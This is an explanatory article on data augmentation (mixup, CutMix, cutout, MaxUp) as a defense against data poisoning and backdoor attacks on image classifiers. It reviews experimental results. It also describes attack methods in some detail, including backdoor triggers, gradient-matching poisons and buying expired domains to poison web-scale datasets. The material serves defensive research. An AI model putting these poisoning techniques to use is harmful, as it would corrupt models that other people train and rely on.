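# Data augmentation and input mixing as defenses against data poisoning

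## What is data poisoning, and what are mixup, CutMix and the other augmentations?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or inserts training examples, called poisons, so that a model trained on them misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known case was a 2006 attack on a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Most research since then has dealt with image classifiers. One family of proposed defenses uses data augmentation, the routine practice of flipping, cropping, blending or cutting up images before training on them.

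An attacker could poison a dataset of images scraped from the web by buying expired domains. LAION-400M, a public dataset of roughly 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains have expired and are for sale. A buyer can put any picture at the old address but can't change the caption, which is in the published list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, and that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten such datasets. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They proposed publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every picture so that anyone downloading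 the dataset can detect a swap, though harmless resizing or re-encoding would also be flagged.

### What attackers want, and how researchers score them

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model output a class the attacker chose in advance, the target class, whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and then put it on an input after deployment. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early demonstration in which a small yellow sticker made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the basic version, the attacker also changes labels. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), for example, the attacker takes at most $\lfloor rN \rfloor$ images from outside the target class, where $r$ is the poisoning rate and $N$ is the number of training images, adds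 the trigger and relabels them as the target class. Clean-label backdoors leave the labels unchanged and, according to NIST, typically need more poisoned samples to work. Researchers measure success as the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. They also check clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified test data, because a backdoor that lowers it is easy to notice.

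In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one or a few specific test images, without adding a trigger or otherwise modifying them, while leaving its other predictions unchanged. The poisons are usually clean-label, meaning they are correctly labeled photographs with changes too small to notice. A perturbation budget limits how much each pixel can change, so a budget of 8/255 allows up to eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that one method described as clean-label produced extremely noisy pictures when run at 25.5/255, and that every attack they tried was weaker at 8/255.

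Targeted attacks can typically poison at most 1% of the training set, which is 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the field's standard test set of tiny photographs in ten classes. An attack counts as successful only if the model outputs the class the attacker chose, not just any wrong class. The poison success rate is the share of runs that succeed, and this average can conceal large differences between attacks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 toward each of the nine wrong classes, training eight models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. A test on 20 random targets, the number used in the early experiments with augmentation, can therefore produce a high or low success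 rate partly by luck.

The remaining goal is to ruin the model's accuracy, which researchers call availability poisoning. The poisoner may be someone who posts photographs online and does not want a company to train on them. They can add faint noise before uploading, so that a model trained on the photographs does badly on clean images. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced the idea under that name. They call the person adding the noise the "defender", but in work on backdoors the defender is the person training the model, so the terms "data owner" and "model trainer" are clearer here. The owner can change only their own images, once, and has no influence on the training. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues perturbed the entire training set within 8/255. The attack succeeds if accuracy on clean images is low. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image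 network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93% on CIFAR-10, where blind guessing gives 10%. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, extends the aim to image generators, where success means that the generator produces poor pictures or fails to imitate a particular person or style.

Percentages of poisoned data are hard to compare between papers. An attacker who puts a trigger on 10% of one CIFAR-10 class has poisoned 1% of the training set, and a paper may report either number. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that an attack's success at a fixed percentage of the whole training set depends strongly on the size of that set.

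### The two-level problem

The attacker moves first and changes the data. The victim then trains on it, normally and in good faith, and the trained model decides whether the attack worked. So the attacker has to choose changes by their effect on somebody else's optimization. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, write this as

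$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_j^{t}, \theta(\Delta)),\, y_j^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

$$\text{where } \theta(\Delta) \text{ is the } \theta \text{ that minimizes} \quad \frac{\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_1+\Delta_1,\theta),\,y_1\big)+\dots+\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_N+\Delta_N,\theta),\,y_N\big)}{N}.$$

The lower line describes the victim's training. $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that is small when the prediction matches the label. The victim finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the images $x_i + \Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the attacker's change to image $i$ and is zero for all but a few images. The upper line describes the attacker's aim, which is to find changes within the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$ that make the trained network give the $T$ target images $x_j^t$ the wrong labels $y_j^{\mathrm{adv}}$.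 $\mathcal{C}$ limits how many pixels change if the attacker uses a visible patch, or how much any pixel's value changes if the attacker uses an invisible perturbation.

Nobody solves this exactly for a modern network, because checking a single candidate $\Delta$ would take a full training run. A backdoor attacker can skip the search and set $\Delta$ by a fixed rule, such as a small square in the corner. Targeted attacks approximate the solution on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains before the victim's model exists. These attacks depend heavily on how well the surrogate matches the victim. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training scheme, and note that attacks without this knowledge perform much worse.

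For availability poisoning, the upper line changes. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives the objective as the expected value of $-\mathcal{L}(F(x), y)$ over clean data, so minimizing it raises the clean loss. Huang and colleagues instead chose noise that minimizes the *training* loss, which leaves little loss to drive learning from the image itself.

Augmentation changes the lower line. A victim who augments minimizes the loss on randomly transformed versions of $x_i + \Delta_i$, and so ends up with different parameters than the attacker planned for.

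### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

How much of the network the victim trains also matters. When the victim trains from scratch, all parameters start at random values and the poisons are present throughout training. In the most common form of transfer learning, the victim instead takes a network someone else has trained, freezes the part that turns an image into a list of features (the feature extractor), and fits only a new final layer. Xu and colleagues, for example, froze a network trained on the related CIFAR-100 dataset and fitted a new layer to 250 images per class from CIFAR-10.

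A frozen feature extractor makes the attacker's job much easier. If it is a popular public model, the attacker can download it and see exactly where a poison and a target will lie in its feature space. When a model is trained from scratch, the attacker has no fixed feature space to work with, because the model learns its features while the poisons are in the data. A defense that works in one of these settings may do little in the other.

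Small details of training can matter nearly as much. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced two attacks designed mainly for transfer learning, which succeeded 92% and 88% of the time in set-ups close to the original ones. When they added ordinary random flips and crops to the training, which the original tests had left out, the success rates fell to 51% and 19%.

### Empirical and certified defenses

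The evidence for an empirical defense comes from tests in which researchers run known attacks against it and count how many succeed. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning poisoned data, says a defense should make the attack fail on its targets and keep the model's accuracy close to what clean training data would have given. *SAGE* also reports how much training data a defense discards; augmentation discards none. Such tests can't establish how well a defense would work against untried attacks, especially adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind.

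A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. One kind that NIST lists splits the training data into disjoint subsets, trains a separate model on each and predicts the class that gets the most votes from the models. Each inserted poison falls into one subset, so ten poisons can corrupt at most ten votes, and a class that leads by more than twenty votes wins regardless of what the poisons look like. The proof does not cover attacks beyond its limit, and the limit can take different forms. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes limits on how far an attacker may shift the training examples from limits on how many examples the attacker may replace.

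The augmentations below are empirical defenses, except for mixing combined with random noise. For that combination, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) proves a privacy guarantee that also limits how much a few poisoned examples can affect the model.

### The augmentations

Image networks usually train on a randomly altered version of each picture. The standard recipe for CIFAR-10 pads each image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random window of the original 32×32 size and mirrors it half the time. Heavy augmentation makes strong changes to color, shape or content. Input mixing combines two or more training examples and combines their labels to match.

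Mixup blends whole images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples at random, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, and train on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The label $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else, so the blended label splits its weight between two classes. The coefficient $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is drawn from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every value is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, nearly all draws fall close to 0 or 1, so training becomes nearly the same as training without blending.

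The $k$-way version blends $k$ images:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i, \qquad \tilde{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i = 1.$$

The weights are either drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution (the extension of the Beta distribution to more than two shares) or set to $1/k$ each, as in *DP-InstaHide*. Zhang and colleagues tried mixing three or more images in 2017 but dropped the idea because it took more computation without further improving accuracy. Researchers later returned to it as a defense against poisoning.

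Cutout sets a randomly placed square of the image to zero and keeps the label. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, compute the new image as $\tilde{x} = M \odot x$, where the mask $M$ is 0 inside the square and 1 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. On CIFAR-10 they used a 16×16 square, a quarter of the image. They let the square extend past the image's edge and found this critical to good performance, apparently because training also requires some mostly intact examples.

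CutMix fills the hole with a piece of another image. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, define

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B.$$

For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the box has sides $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image. This fraction is also the weight of the pasted image's label. Yun and colleagues draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1.

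If the first image is a cat and the second is a truck, both 32×32, and $\lambda = 0.75$, mixup makes every pixel three quarters cat and one quarter truck. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 40 in the truck image becomes 160, and the result looks like a cat with a faint truck showing through. CutMix pastes in a box from the truck image with sides of $32 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 16$ pixels. The box covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels (if it lies fully inside the frame) and leaves the rest of the cat image unchanged. Both methods label the result 0.75 cat and 0.25 truck. The usual cross-entropy loss is then $-0.75\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.25\log p_{\text{truck}}$, where each $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. This loss is lowest when the network assigns 75% to cat and 25% to truck.

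MaxUp is a rule for choosing among augmented copies, and works with any of the methods above. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, make $m$ random copies $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ of each image and train only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le m} \mathcal{L}(x'_j, \theta)\Big].$$

In their ImageNet experiments $m$ was 4. The network evaluates all $m$ copies but computes gradients, which takes more compute, for only one. A passage in *DP-InstaHide* describes MaxUp as picking the lowest loss, which looks like a mistake, since the paper's own experiments use the highest.

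*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) uses a search algorithm to look for the augmentation policy with the best validation accuracy, out of about $10^{32}$ possible ones. A policy consists of many sub-policies, each with two operations, such as rotation or shearing, and a probability and strength for each operation. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduces the search to two settings, the number of operations $N$ and their common strength $M$, and picks the operations at random from a list of 14. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 77.6% accuracy with either method.

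Adding noise is the simplest of these augmentations. It replaces an input $x$ with $\tilde{x} = x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is random, and keeps the label. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia et al.) treats this as a kind of mixing that combines an image with a random point instead of a second image.

Except for noise, which has its own long history, these methods were designed to improve accuracy. Mixup reduced the CIFAR-10 test error of one ResNet-18 variant from 5.6% to 4.2%. Cutout reduced that of another from 4.72% to 3.99%, and CutMix reduced the ImageNet error of a ResNet-50 from 23.68% to 21.40%. The closest the original papers came to a poisoning test was an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Test error at the end of training was 16.6% with ordinary training and 6.4% with mixup. Unlike random label errors, though, poisons push the model in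 a direction the attacker chooses. In 2020 Borgnia and colleagues tested unmodified versions of mixup, cutout, CutMix and MaxUp against deliberate attacks.

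## Why would mixing training images weaken a poison?

Researchers have proposed four explanations. Mixing may dilute the poison, smooth the boundaries between classes or cut triggers apart, and MaxUp may penalize sharp changes in the loss. Two of these explanations draw on theorems about related problems rather than poisoning itself. The poisoning experiments mostly compare whole training recipes, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

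### Dilution

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia et al.) hypothesizes that mixing weakens a poison by diluting it. A poisoning attack depends on a small set of altered images, and mixing combines each of them with other images that are probably clean. Suppose an attacker alters 1% of the training images by up to 16/255 per pixel, and the trainer blends $k$ images with equal weights. The chance that a blend contains at least one poison is $1-0.99^k$, but the perturbation from a single poison shrinks to $1/k$ of its size, or at most $16/(255k)$ per pixel.

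| Images per blend | Blends containing a poison | Largest change per pixel | Weight of the poison's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16/255 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 8/255 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4/255 | 1/4 |

These numbers come from simple arithmetic, not from a paper. Mixing spreads the poison over more samples without reducing the total, because twice as many samples each carry it at half the strength. So dilution can help only if halving a perturbation's size cuts its damage by more than half.

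The weights also matter. In their 2020 experiments, Borgnia and colleagues drew them at random, with every combination equally likely. By a similar calculation, a poison then makes up more than half the image in 50% of the two-way blends that include it but in only 12.5% of the four-way blends, so two-way mixing often leaves a poison close to full strength.

Gradient matching, a targeted attack, offers a rough check on whether shrinking a perturbation is enough. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced it. The attacker would like the victim to train on the target image with the wrong label, but can't insert that image into the dataset. Instead, the attacker alters other images so that they push the network's parameters in the same direction as the mislabeled target would. Let $g_{\text{target}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the mislabeled target, taken with respect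 to the parameters, and $g_i$ the same gradient for the poisoned image $x_i+\Delta_i$. The attacker chooses the perturbations to minimize

$$1-\cos\Big(g_{\text{target}},\; \sum_{i} g_i\Big),$$

where the cosine is 1 when the target's gradient and the poisons' combined gradient point the same way. A victim who then lowers the loss on the poisons also tends to lower the attacker's loss on the target.

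*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that this attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 75% of the time with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 50% of the time with 8/255. Shrinking the perturbation therefore weakens the attack without stopping it. The comparison probably understates the effect of mixing, because the attacker optimized the weaker poisons for the smaller budget, whereas mixing shrinks poisons optimized for the larger one.

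Besides diluting a poison, mixing disrupts it by changing the image on which the victim trains. The attacker matched the gradient at the image $x_i+\Delta_i$, but the victim computes it at a blend that may look quite different. Liu and colleagues found that a model's output varies a great deal around poisoned images, and argue that even slight changes can make a poison ineffective. Geiping and colleagues found support for this in an experiment where the victim used random flips and crops that the attacker had not planned for, and the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. A flip doesn't shrink the perturbation, so disruption can stop a poison without dilution. When the attacker included flips and crops while computing the poisons, the success rate was 91.25%, which suggests that an attacker could prepare for mixing as well.

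"Dilution" can also mean weakening the link between a trigger and its label. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, says that mixup and CutMix help dilute backdoor triggers, citing *DP-InstaHide*. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain how this might work in semi-supervised learning, where most images have no labels and the model trains partly on its own predictions. They point out that mixup leaves the trigger recognizable. Blending a triggered image from the target class "bird" with an image of a horse pairs the trigger with a label that is partly "horse". Doing this across all classes should weaken the link between the trigger and "bird". They always give the clean, labeled image the larger weight, so that the trigger appears mostly with other labels.

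Wang and colleagues' full defense cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%, but this is little evidence of what mixing does, because the other two parts, a blurring filter and a changed loss function, had already brought the rate down from about 90% to 1%. They added mixing mainly to recover accuracy on clean images.

### Smoother class boundaries

In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues wrote that targeted poisoning "gerrymanders" the network's decision boundary, the surface where its prediction switches from one class to another. This leaves the target in a small pocket with the wrong label, while the clean images around it keep their correct labels. Mixup trains the network to change its prediction at a constant rate between one training image and another. Small pockets don't fit this pattern, so mixup should tend to remove them. Borgnia and colleagues offered this explanation of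 their results as a conjecture.

There is a mathematical case that mixup does smooth the network. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, a different group from the one that introduced mixup, treat each blend as a training image $x_i$ moved part of the way toward another image $r$. Expanding the loss around $x_i$ gives the ordinary training loss plus several extra terms. The most important one here is

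$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h''(f(x_i))\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^\top (r-x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and $f$ is the network's raw score before it becomes a probability. The squared part measures how steeply the score changes in the direction of other training images, so the term penalizes steep changes. For two classes with the usual logistic loss, $h''$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so for a given slope the penalty is largest near a decision boundary.

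Zhang and colleagues then prove that, for logistic regression and for networks with the common ReLU activation, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under a small attack on the input. Lowering the mixup loss therefore also limits the damage such an attack can do. The attack size this result covers depends on the angle between each input and the network's gradient at that input. In a small network trained on 100 synthetic points, the least favorable cosine of this angle was 0.06 after training. With $\lambda$ drawn uniformly, the result would cover changes of only about 2% of the length of the shortest input vector (calculated from their formula, not reported in the paper).

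The theorem covers attacks that alter the input to a finished model. A poisoner alters the training data and leaves the target image unchanged, so the proof doesn't rule out a pocket around the target. The expansion is also only an approximation. With $\lambda$ drawn uniformly, the average blend in this analysis lies a third of the way to another image, which is far for an argument based on small steps. Zhang and colleagues found the approximation close on a simple two-dimensional dataset, but this is weaker evidence about deep image classifiers.

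Some experiments connect sharpness with successful poisoning. When Liu and colleagues plotted the training loss around gradient-matching poisons, they found that effective ones created small, sharp regions of high loss. They then added noise to the training images, some of it random and some optimized to leave the model's predictions unchanged. The plots became smoother, and in the best variants poison success fell from 75% to 0%. This is decent evidence that smoothing weakens poisons, but the noise also disrupts the perturbations directly, and the sharp regions were around the poisons, not the target.

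*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on backdoors, finds that the sparsely populated margin between classes is much easier to reshape than the dense interior of a class. With five to ten relabeled points in the margin, the probability that the model assigned every margin point to the attacker's class rose above 95%. Here the poisons move a boundary through nearly empty space instead of carving out a small pocket. Mixup might still help by filling some of that space with blended images, but this is speculation.

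### Cutting up the trigger

Many backdoor triggers are small patches, and CutMix can paste over them. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025), which uses CutMix as a comparison, explains that mixing patches disrupts the "spatial integrity of triggers".

A 16×16 CutMix box whose center is equally likely to be anywhere in a 32×32 image leaves a 4×4 trigger in the middle completely intact about 61% of the time. The trigger covers positions 14 to 18 along each side, so the box touches it if the box's center lies between 6 and 26 in both directions, which has probability $(20/32)^2 \approx 39\%$. The box covers the whole trigger if its center lies between 10 and 22 in both directions, which has probability $(12/32)^2 \approx 14\%$. CutMix normally varies the size of the box, and averaging over all sizes raises the probabilities of touching and fully covering the trigger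 to about 65% and 35%. These are calculations for an idealized case, not measurements.

If hiding the trigger were all that CutMix did, these numbers would make it a fairly weak defense. But it also changes which labels appear with the trigger. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix often produces images that carry part of the target label but contain no trigger, so the network has to learn what the target class really looks like. The same geometry shows how common such images are. A triggered image can either receive a box from another image or supply the box itself:

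| Role of the triggered image | Weight of target label | Trigger intact | Trigger in part | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the box | 75% | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Supplies the box | 25% | 14% | 25% | 61% |

This assumes that the other image is clean and comes from another class. If both roles are equally likely, images with an intact trigger have an average target weight of 66%, and images with no trigger average 34%. The trigger is still correlated with the label but no longer predicts it reliably.

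Mixup preserves the link between trigger and label because it scales both by the same proportion. If a triggered image makes up 75% of a blend, the trigger appears at 75% of its original contrast and the target label has a weight of 75%. A network can fit these examples by learning to predict the label weight from the trigger's contrast, and will then assign the target class when the trigger appears at full contrast. Wang and colleagues' weighting rule keeps both values below 50% but doesn't break the link between them.

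Mixup may even encourage a network to use such a trigger. In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) studied linear classifiers for two classes where one feature hardly varies within a class and another varies a lot. They proved that mixup pushes the weight on the variable feature toward zero as the other feature becomes constant. A fixed patch resembles the nearly constant feature, and the varied appearance of cats in photographs resembles the variable one.

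They tested this on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. In every training image, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to a small positive or negative number that revealed the class, and they left the test images unchanged. Logistic regression with mixup relied on that pixel, so it had high test error at every mixing strength they tried. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, gave much lower error. A small neural network showed the same pattern on handwritten digits whose background color revealed the class. These models are far simpler than the ones in most poisoning research, and every training image contained the revealing feature. Still, this is the most direct theoretical reason to expect mixup to do badly against a fixed patch.

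In *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, Park, Yun and Chun (2022) extend to CutMix the analysis of mixup as a penalty on steep changes. They find another difference between the two methods, which is that the penalty on a pair of pixels depends on how often both are replaced together. For mixup, the penalty's strength is $(1-\lambda)^2$ for every pair, however far apart the pixels are. For CutMix, it is large for neighboring pixels and small for distant ones, since a box tends to replace neighbors together. They also saw this pattern in the gradients of networks trained on ImageNet. It suggests that CutMix should discourage a network from reacting strongly to a small cluster of pixels, such as a patch, though they were not studying backdoors.

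### MaxUp as a penalty on large gradients

Gong and colleagues analyzed MaxUp, which trains on the worst of several random copies, for the case where the copies differ by Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Noise raises the loss in some copies and lowers it in others, and if the trainer averages over the copies, these effects cancel to first order. Picking the worst copy keeps only the increase. With $m$ copies, the expected loss is

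$$\mathcal{L}(x,\theta) + c_{m,\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)\|_2 + O(\sigma^2), \qquad 0.23\,\sigma\sqrt{\log m}\le c_{m,\sigma}\le \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{\log m}.$$

The extra term penalizes a loss that changes quickly when the pixels change. $c_{m,\sigma}$ is about $1.03\sigma$ for four copies and about $1.42\sigma$ for eight (standard values for the largest of several normal random numbers). Doubling the copies from four to eight therefore raises the penalty by less than half.

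In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues said that MaxUp's good results against gradient matching supported this reading. It would also fit with the sharp regions that Liu and colleagues found around effective poisons. But the theorem covers only Gaussian noise, and Borgnia and colleagues used MaxUp with four cutout copies. Cutout blacks out a large square, which is not a small random change to the pixels, so the theorem doesn't establish that a gradient penalty explains their result, though the interpretation is plausible.

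MaxUp may also work against patch triggers in a simpler way, by tending to choose copies in which cutout has hidden the patch, because hiding a patch the network relies on should raise the loss. With the patch and box sizes used above, a single cutout hides the whole patch 14% of the time, but at least one of four does so 45% of the time. These percentages are again calculations, not experimental results.

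### What each explanation predicts will fail

If mixing works by diluting the poison, the defense should weaken as the share of poisoned images grows. When every image is poisoned, as with unlearnable examples, the trainer has no clean images to mix in. Dilution should also fail against a trigger that the network can still detect at a quarter of its original contrast.

Smoothing should do little against an attacker who surrounds the target with many poisons, because the target is then no longer in an isolated pocket. Convex Polytope, an attack on fine-tuned models, surrounds the target this way in feature space. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues give this as the reason Convex Polytope withstands augmentation better than an older, simpler attack.

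Cutting a box out of an image should work badly against triggers that cover the whole image, because the rest of the pattern stays in place. Wang and colleagues report that the successful triggers in semi-supervised learning are repetitive patterns of this kind, and that ordinary augmentation easily removes small squares. CutMix should also work badly against the faint perturbations of targeted poisons, because a 16×16 box leaves at least three quarters of the pixels at full strength. Mixup should do worst against a small, fixed patch that appears on every image of the target class.

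The two explanations of MaxUp lead to different predictions. If it works as a gradient penalty, it limits the effect of small changes, so it should help more against faint perturbations than against a bright patch. If it works by finding copies in which the poison's pattern is hidden, cutout should do well against a patch but poorly against a faint pattern spread over the whole image, because no single square can cover it.

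## Do mixup and CutMix stop backdoor triggers?

CutMix greatly weakens backdoors whose trigger is a small patch, at least when the victim trains with it from the start. Mixup helps less, and it doesn't help at all when the patch appears on every image of the target class. Researchers have hardly tested either method against triggers that cover the whole image, and most of the evidence on those triggers comes from attempts to repair models that already have a backdoor.

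### The first experiments, with small patches

In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues added 4×4 patches to CIFAR-10 training images of one class, the target class, without changing the labels, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the result. They then put the patch on test images from another class and measured how often the network assigned them to the target class. They ran one version with patches on every training image of the target class and another with patches on only 10% of them (1% of the training set). They repeated the experiment a year later in *DP-InstaHide*.

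| Target-class images patched | Training | Poison success, 2020 | Poison success, 2021 | Clean accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No mixing | 100% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| All | Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| All | CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 94.2% |
| 10% | No mixing | 57% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| 10% | Mixup | 42% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| 10% | CutMix | 23% | 7.0% | 95.1% |

When every image in the target class was patched, clean accuracy fell by about nine points. That class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the loss suggests that the network failed on nearly all of the class's unpatched images. It had learned to recognize the patch and little else about the class. Mixup made no difference, as expected if it scales the patch and the label by the same proportion. CutMix returned accuracy to normal and sharply reduced poison success, which supports the explanation that it works by showing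 the network parts of the target class without the patch.

A real attacker would probably not patch a whole class, because the victim could easily notice the lost accuracy. Patching 10% of the class is more realistic, and in that case mixup did roughly halve poison success in 2021. The other 90% gave the network plenty of unpatched examples, so it depended less on the patch even without mixup.

A trigger patch can remain effective even when another image is blended over it, and the detection method STRIP uses this. It blends each test image with other images and checks whether the prediction changes. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes STRIP as flagging inputs whose predictions have abnormally low entropy, meaning that the model stays unusually confident.

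### Why the two papers disagree

When the whole class was patched, CutMix left poison success at 36% in the first paper and 14.1% in the second. The simplest explanation is that the first paper used 4 runs and the second used 20. The 2021 runs used different pairs of classes, and some pairs are probably much easier to confuse than others, so an average over four runs could be far off. Neither paper reports how much the runs varied.

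The position of the patch may also matter. In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues placed it at random in each image, but their 2020 paper doesn't specify the position. If the earlier patches were always in a corner, CutMix would have overlapped them less often. In an idealized calculation that ignores random crops, a 16×16 CutMix box overlaps a randomly placed 4×4 patch about 31% of the time but a corner patch only 14% of the time.

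The mixup results differ too. With 10% of the class patched, mixup cut poison success by about a quarter in 2020 and by about half in 2021. The random blending weights used in 2020 sometimes left a patch close to full strength, whereas the equal weights in *DP-InstaHide* would always have halved it. But the undefended rate also fell, from 57% to 45.6%, which a change in mixup can't explain, so the choice of classes or the patches themselves must account for some of the difference. The 2021 numbers are the better estimate because they average over five times as many runs.

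### Subtler patch attacks

*DP-InstaHide* also includes two subtler patch attacks, with 20 trials each. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker shows the patch only at test time. The attacker faintly alters the training images so that the network's features for them resemble its features for patched images. Poison success fell from 60% to 20% with mixup and to 10% with CutMix. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts correctly labeled images to make them hard to recognize, then adds a patch, which becomes the easiest way for the network to predict the label. Success fell from 65% to 25% with mixup and to 15% with CutMix.

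These drops are large enough to be convincing, but the difference between mixup and CutMix is only two trials out of 20 in each case, which is too small to show that either works better. The hidden-trigger result doesn't fit the idea that CutMix works by cutting up patches, because the training images contained no patches. CutMix must have weakened that attack in another way, perhaps by disturbing the faint alterations or by making the network rely less on any small group of pixels.

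CutMix has also worked in training without labels. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) tested i-CutMix, a version adapted to self-supervised learning, on datasets with 0.5% and 1% of images poisoned. Attack success was low, and accuracy was higher than with PatchSearch, which removes suspicious images from the training set. Adding either PatchSearch or the paper's own cleaning method improved the results further, which suggests that augmentation and data cleaning counter partly different poisons.

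### Why a whole-image trigger should survive cutting

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) divides backdoors into patch-based attacks and whole-image attacks, whose trigger changes the entire picture. In a blended attack, the attacker overlays a faint picture or noise pattern on the image. A sinusoidal attack adds faint stripes. WaNet, a geometric attack, bends the image slightly with a smooth warping field. Sample-specific attacks give each image its own faint pattern, so there is no single trigger to look for.

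CutMix can't hide a trigger that repeats across the whole image without covering nearly all of it. For example, if a stripe pattern repeats six times across a 32×32-pixel image, each cycle is about 5.3 pixels wide, and a 16×16-pixel box contains three full cycles. Pasting a clean box of that size into the striped image leaves three quarters of the striped image visible. When the striped image supplies the box instead, the clean image gains a clearly recognizable piece of the pattern. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it may well detect the stripes from such a piece.

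CutMix can separate a small patch from the target label, but it can't do this with stripes, because every part of a poisoned image contains them. If a box from a poisoned image covers 25% of the blend, it brings 25% of the pattern and gives the target label a weight of 25%. CutMix therefore preserves the link between stripes and label, as mixup does. The same is true of a warp, because every piece of a warped image is still warped, although a small piece may be harder to recognize as warped.

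Semi-supervised learning normally uses heavy augmentation from the start of training, but the repetitive whole-image triggers that Wang and colleagues describe survive it. Heavy augmentation alone therefore doesn't stop every backdoor, though this doesn't show how well CutMix would work.

### Measured results by trigger type

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) has the widest comparison, covering six triggers. Its tests used mixup or cutout while fine-tuning networks that already had a backdoor on a small set of clean images. All the networks were small WideResNets, trained on CIFAR-10 except for the reflection attack, which used traffic signs. The table gives the attack success rates.

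| Trigger | Before repair | After mixup | After cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 checkerboard patch | 100% | 68.22% | 28.17% |
| 3×3 patch computed from the network | 100% | 96.20% | 50.22% |
| 3×3 patch, clean-label | 99.21% | 93.77% | 73.33% |
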